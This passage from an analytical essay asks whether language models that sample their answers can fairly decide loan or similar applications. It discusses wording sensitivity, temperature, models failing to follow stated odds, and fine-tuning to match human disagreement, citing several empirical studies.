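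The best defence of the matched model is that it doesn't change anyone's chances. If the bank used to assign files to officers at random, as many courts assign judges, every applicant with this file already had a 0.7 chance. The model makes visible a lottery that people already accept, and anyone who objects to the model seems bound to object to how those courts assign judges too.

The outcome of a case depends partly on which official decides it. Manchanda and colleagues compared similar cases and found that the same magistrate decided them alike 76 percent of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time. Loosely applied, the formula above attributes 24 points of the resulting 45 percent disagreement to inconsistency (or unrecorded differences between the cases) and 21 to lasting disagreement between magistrates. Simple rules fitted most of the magistrates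 well. After the researchers removed the unexplained cases, a decision tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85 percent of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. But the rules differed between magistrates, and for defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for two of them gave opposite answers 94 percent of the time.

Manchanda and colleagues call the 55 percent figure close to random guessing, but magistrates granted release without cash bail in only 17.5 percent of the cases, and two random draws at that rate would agree 71 percent of the time. The figure must therefore depend on which cases and magistrates the matching brought together, so it probably doesn't describe the whole caseload. The gap between 76 and 55 percent is better evidence because it compares magistrates with themselves.

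That gap also weakens the analogy. Everyone on a court list shares the same magistrate, so similar defendants on that list tend to get the same decision. In the terms used earlier for thresholds, each magistrate is a draw shared by a group, whereas the model draws a fresh sample for each file. The bank could imitate the court by drawing one simulated officer to decide a whole batch of files, but ordinary sampling doesn't do this.

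Officials also give reasons. The form that Harris County magistrates complete has a space for the reasons and evidence behind the decision, and the magistrate certifies that he explained them to the defendant or the defendant's lawyer. A language model can write reasons too, but if it samples its answer first, it could have written equally fluent reasons for the opposite answer. If it writes its reasoning first, the reasoning may determine the answer, but chance partly determined the reasoning. Human reasons can also be rationalisations, but an official who writes them down commits himself to reasons that a colleague can check against his next case.

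The difference is clearest on appeal, when a reviewer can ask whether an official misread the file or applied the wrong rule. If the refused applicant appeals to a second sample from the same model, he gets another 0.7 chance without any check on whether the refusal was a mistake. Manchanda and colleagues regard human recourse as essential, partly because errors in criminal records are common. A model given an erroneous file will use the wrong probability on every draw.

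A bank could supply most of what is missing by storing its draws, requiring reasons and employing human reviewers. But it would then have to explain why it still decided by random draw. A county with tens of thousands of hearings a year needs many magistrates, and they will differ whatever it does. A bank can avoid that variation, because a single model can decide every file by the same rule. The best remaining reason for variety is the danger described in the previous section, that one rule used everywhere shuts out the same people everywhere. That is a reason for different lenders to decide differently, but not for one lender to give identical applicants different answers.

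### Two applicants, two texts

The defence has so far assumed premise 3 of the argument from equal chances, that a stochastic model gives identical inputs the same outcome distribution. But two people almost never submit the same text. Applicants with the same income, debts and history may describe them in different words, and the wording can affect a language model's outcome distribution. Even if the similarity metric counts only the facts, the model isn't guaranteed to give the two applicants equal chances.

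Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested this with 1,000 complaints by American consumers about banks and other financial firms, taken from a public database. Two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-5-mini (2025), rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, such as that of an older college graduate with a high income or a young person with a high school education and a low income. They were told to change the style and preserve every fact. Each model then judged its own rewrites, with GPT-4o-mini set to temperature 0, and returned a single answer: no action, a correction without payment, or a monetary remedy. Jev 1.13.0, a 2026 system from TypeSafe, judged both sets of rewrites and returned a probability for each remedy.

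Priest turned Jev's probabilities into decisions by awarding money whenever the probability of a monetary remedy exceeded a threshold. He set the threshold so that Jev awarded money as often as the OpenAI model it was compared with. The last column of the table, which can be calculated from the two before it, gives the chance that if one version of a complaint wins money, another version of the same complaint doesn't.

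| System | Versions awarded money | Pairs of versions with different monetary decisions | Chance that another version of a winning complaint loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Jev, on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites | 8.6% | 3.3% | 19% |
| Jev, on GPT-5-mini's rewrites | 11.4% | 2.6% | 11% |

Most complaints win no money in any version, which keeps the share of differing pairs low, at 2.6 to 6.3 percent. For complaints that do win money, a change of wording is a serious risk. The decision on money varied across the 36 versions for 14.6 percent of complaints with GPT-4o-mini, 22.9 percent with GPT-5-mini and 10.0 to 12.6 percent with Jev.

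Little of this came from favouring one social group. Complaints written in the style of older, better educated and wealthier people received slightly more generous remedies, but no difference in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point in the 1,000 complaints. In an analysis of Jev's probabilities, the assumed social profile accounted for about 1.6 percent of the variation between versions of a complaint, counting only effects that held across both sets of rewrites, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed nearly all of the variation. Differences between the models that wrote the rewrites accounted for 47 percent, and the order of the options and noise between calls together accounted for 12 percent. Most of the rest probably came from particular choices of phrase.

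Because Jev outputs probabilities, Priest could measure the quantity that individual fairness restricts. The total variation distance between Jev's distributions for two differently worded versions of a complaint, one from each set of rewrites, averaged about 0.09. It was almost the same whether the two versions imitated the same kind of person or different kinds. Reversing the order of the options moved the distribution by 0.058 on average. Two scorings of the same text differed by 0.021, so Jev's probabilities are partly random.

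On GPT-4o-mini's rewrites, applying a threshold to Jev's probabilities produced different monetary decisions in 3.3 percent of pairs, not clearly fewer than GPT-4o-mini's 3.8 percent. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six orders of the options gave 3.2 percent. Jev did much better than GPT-5-mini on the other rewrites, but Priest attributes this to a difference between the systems, since averaging again added little. Jev's scores did vary less between versions than its single most likely answers, but somebody still has to turn a probability into a payment, and any threshold separates complaints that are almost the same. Drawing the remedy at random would not solve the problem either, since separate draws can differ even when the chances are equal.

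Priest also rewrote every complaint in one plain style before GPT-4o-mini decided it. This reduced the model's education gap by 94 percent and its wealth gap by 87 percent, but had no clear effect on the instability of individual decisions. With Jev, the same rewriting reversed the age and education gaps. A majority vote across three standard styles lowered the share of differing pairs only from 4.1 to 3.6 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3 to 1.9 percent for Jev.

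To test whether the rewrites had changed the facts, Priest had two other language models check a sample. One found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3 percent of the rewrites and the other in 11.7 percent, and they seldom agreed about which rewrites had changed. After he removed every rewrite that either had flagged, the share of differing pairs was still 94 percent of its former level for GPT-4o-mini and 92 percent for Jev. The systems also responded to content, and adding a documented bank error and a loss moved their decisions far more than any change of style. The main reservations are that models imitated the styles, real complainants may write differently, and Priest made the comparisons of monetary decisions after seeing his main results. He also tested only one prompt, on one kind of complaint. The figures show that these three systems fail to treat like cases alike in this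 task, but other systems may do better or worse.

### Noise between calls

A bank that wants less random answers can lower the model's temperature. Repeated calls with the same text will then return the same answer more often. Differently worded texts may still get different answers, and lowering the temperature can make their answers differ more often.

Suppose the model accepts one wording of a file with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. If each decision is drawn separately, two applicants who use the same wording get different results 42 percent of the time, and two who use different wordings do so 58 percent of the time. At temperature 0, the model always accepts the first wording and always refuses the second, so these rates become 0 and 100 percent. This removes chance from the decision but makes the result depend entirely on a difference in wording that doesn't justify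 it.

Feng and colleagues observed a milder form of this. They gave Qwen3.6-27B the same 40 comparisons of candidate answers under 48 wordings of the instructions, and lowered the temperature from 1 to 0. Their measure of disagreement between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while their measure of dependence on wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Dependence on wording rose less for Gemma4-31B-IT, the other model in this experiment, and the increase recurred for both models on 320 new comparisons and on 24 new wordings. Qwen's answers under different wordings still agreed more often at temperature 0, 71 percent of the time compared with 57 percent at temperature 1, because the reduction in noise outweighed the greater dependence on wording. These were judgments about the quality of answers, and the rewording was in the instructions, so the numbers don't carry over to loan files, though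 the mechanism could.

If an auditor makes only a few calls with each wording, the average answers will differ between wordings by chance, and the auditor may mistake this noise for dependence on wording. Before Feng and colleagues corrected for the noise, their measure of dependence for Qwen was 0.055 at both temperatures, because the noise shrank by about as much as the real dependence grew.

Audits of discrimination face the same difficulty. For *AgentFairBench*, a test of models that make decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) presented the same profile under six kinds of name, which suggested different combinations of race and gender. They also repeated identical calls to measure how much the scores varied by chance. Six random scores naturally span a wider range than two. If the noise follows a bell curve, the spread across the six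 names is expected to be 2.25 times the difference between two identical calls, even when names have no effect. In an early draft, they found a ratio of about 2.4 and mistook it for evidence of substantial disparity.

After correcting the comparison, Morla and colleagues analysed 7,909 decisions by four models from two companies. The name effects that remained were all in hiring, where names suggesting white men scored lowest. These effects were small, between 0.16 and 0.31 standard deviations of the noise between identical calls. If that is the difference in average score between two names, the favoured name would score higher only 55 to 59 percent of the time. For a single applicant, random variation between calls matters more than the name. Over thousands of applicants, that variation averages out but the effect of the name doesn't, so the name effect may still be the worse injustice despite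 being smaller.

Noise can also make a biased procedure look better. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases and varied details that should make no legal difference. Models whose sentences changed more often tended to show less systematic bias. This doesn't make inconsistency desirable, because a model that picked every sentence at random would be free of bias against any group but useless as a judge.

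### Asking a model to draw lots

So far the randomness has come from the way a model samples its words. An institution might instead tell the model what odds to use, for example by asking it to accept 70 percent of files like this one. Experiments in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this would not work.

In one test, a model had to choose one of four computer servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict its choice. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini-3.1 Pro inspected one server 70 percent of the time, another 30 percent, and the other two almost never. An attacker who noticed this would succeed on 99.9 percent of attempts, compared with 75 percent against an even choice. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3.0-Pro, all released in 2025, also failed when asked for a random digit. They often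 described the requested distribution correctly in their reasoning, then departed from it.

The errors depended partly on things that should not matter, such as the order of the options. When asked to choose evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire", models tended to pick "up", but when "up" and "down" came first in the list, they favoured "left" and "right". A bank using such a model may therefore give its applicants different odds depending on whether it lists "accept" or "refuse" first. None of the temperature settings that Gu and colleagues tried removed the problem. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to make the bias worse. One model trained this way, OLMo3-7B-Think, put 69 percent of its probability on a single digit, while its raw version put no more than 14 percent on any digit.

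Showing Gemini-2.5-Pro all its earlier picks made it choose digits much more evenly, but it tended to avoid the digit it had just picked. If a bank's model behaved the same way, an applicant would be less likely to succeed if the previous applicant had succeeded.

A straightforward remedy is to supply the random number from outside the model. The stronger models in the study could turn such a number into a draw from the requested distribution. For a yes-or-no decision, the model need only report a probability, which an ordinary program can compare with a random number from a source that outsiders can check. The bank can then also choose whether identical applicants share that number. But it can't fairly write "accept 70 percent of the time" in a prompt and tell the refused applicant that he had a 0.7 chance.

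### How close the match is

Training a model to produce the right probabilities has had more success than asking it to follow stated odds. Without such training, models tend to vary their answers much less than people do. Dickerson and colleagues used 14 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People picked the less popular patient in 17.31 percent of their answers. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 did so far less often, ranging from 0.24 percent for Llama-3.3-70B to 6.19 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The others were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma3-27B. Most of the models' answers to any one question were therefore the same, so they resembled the decisions of a single confident official more than those of a population.

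When one patient was better in every respect, the models nearly always made the same choice as people. When the considerations conflicted and people disagreed, most models often chose the patient that the majority of people had not chosen. Models are therefore hardest to match to human decisions in the cases where those decisions vary most.

Changing the temperature didn't make the models match human decisions. In most cases each model preferred the same patient at temperatures 0, 1 and (where the model allowed it) 2. The exceptions were erratic. In one scenario both patients were 32, and one had one dependant and took one drink a day, while the other had two dependants and took two. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the first patient 98 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 30 percent at temperature 0. The size of the change is uncertain because there were only ten runs at temperature 0 and each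 model could see its answers to earlier questions. Still, the results show that temperature is a poor way to reproduce human disagreement, because raising it can flatten a model's preferences but can't make the model favour the option that people favour.

Additional training, known as fine-tuning, helped more. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on further decisions by the same people. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58 to 77 percent correct, about as good as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. When the coin toss was a third option, its accuracy rose from 45 to 66 percent. None of the models had used the coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they used it often, but more than 60 percent of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the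 person had tossed the coin. A bank could likewise reproduce how often its officers hesitate without learning which files make them hesitate.

Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small model from 2024, directly on the distribution of people's answers to survey questions, using 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. He measured the distance between the model's distribution and the human one by how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to turn one into the other. The average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on questions left out of training. Choosing the best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires already knowing the human answers.

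The results were much weaker when the model had to produce its own answers. On questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess what 100 people said, the average total variation distance on new questions was still 0.67 after training. At that distance, the model's answer would match a random respondent's only a third of the time, even under the best possible coupling. The training also had side effects, including making the model worse at creative tasks. Results from one small model are weak evidence about what larger ones could achieve, but the gap between choosing from a list and answering freely suggests that a good multiple-choice score may not carry over to free answers.

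The spread of human decisions is also harder to measure for loan files than for polls. Pollsters put the same question to thousands of people, so they can see the distribution that a model should match. A bank usually has only one officer's decision on each file. To learn that a file divides its officers 70 to 30, the bank would have to show it to many of them, without letting them confer, and to some of them more than once. Few banks would do this for every application. They would instead rely on what officers decided about other people with similar files. The applicant's 0.7 would then be an estimate from those decisions, which were also affected by the officers' moods and everything they noticed at interview.
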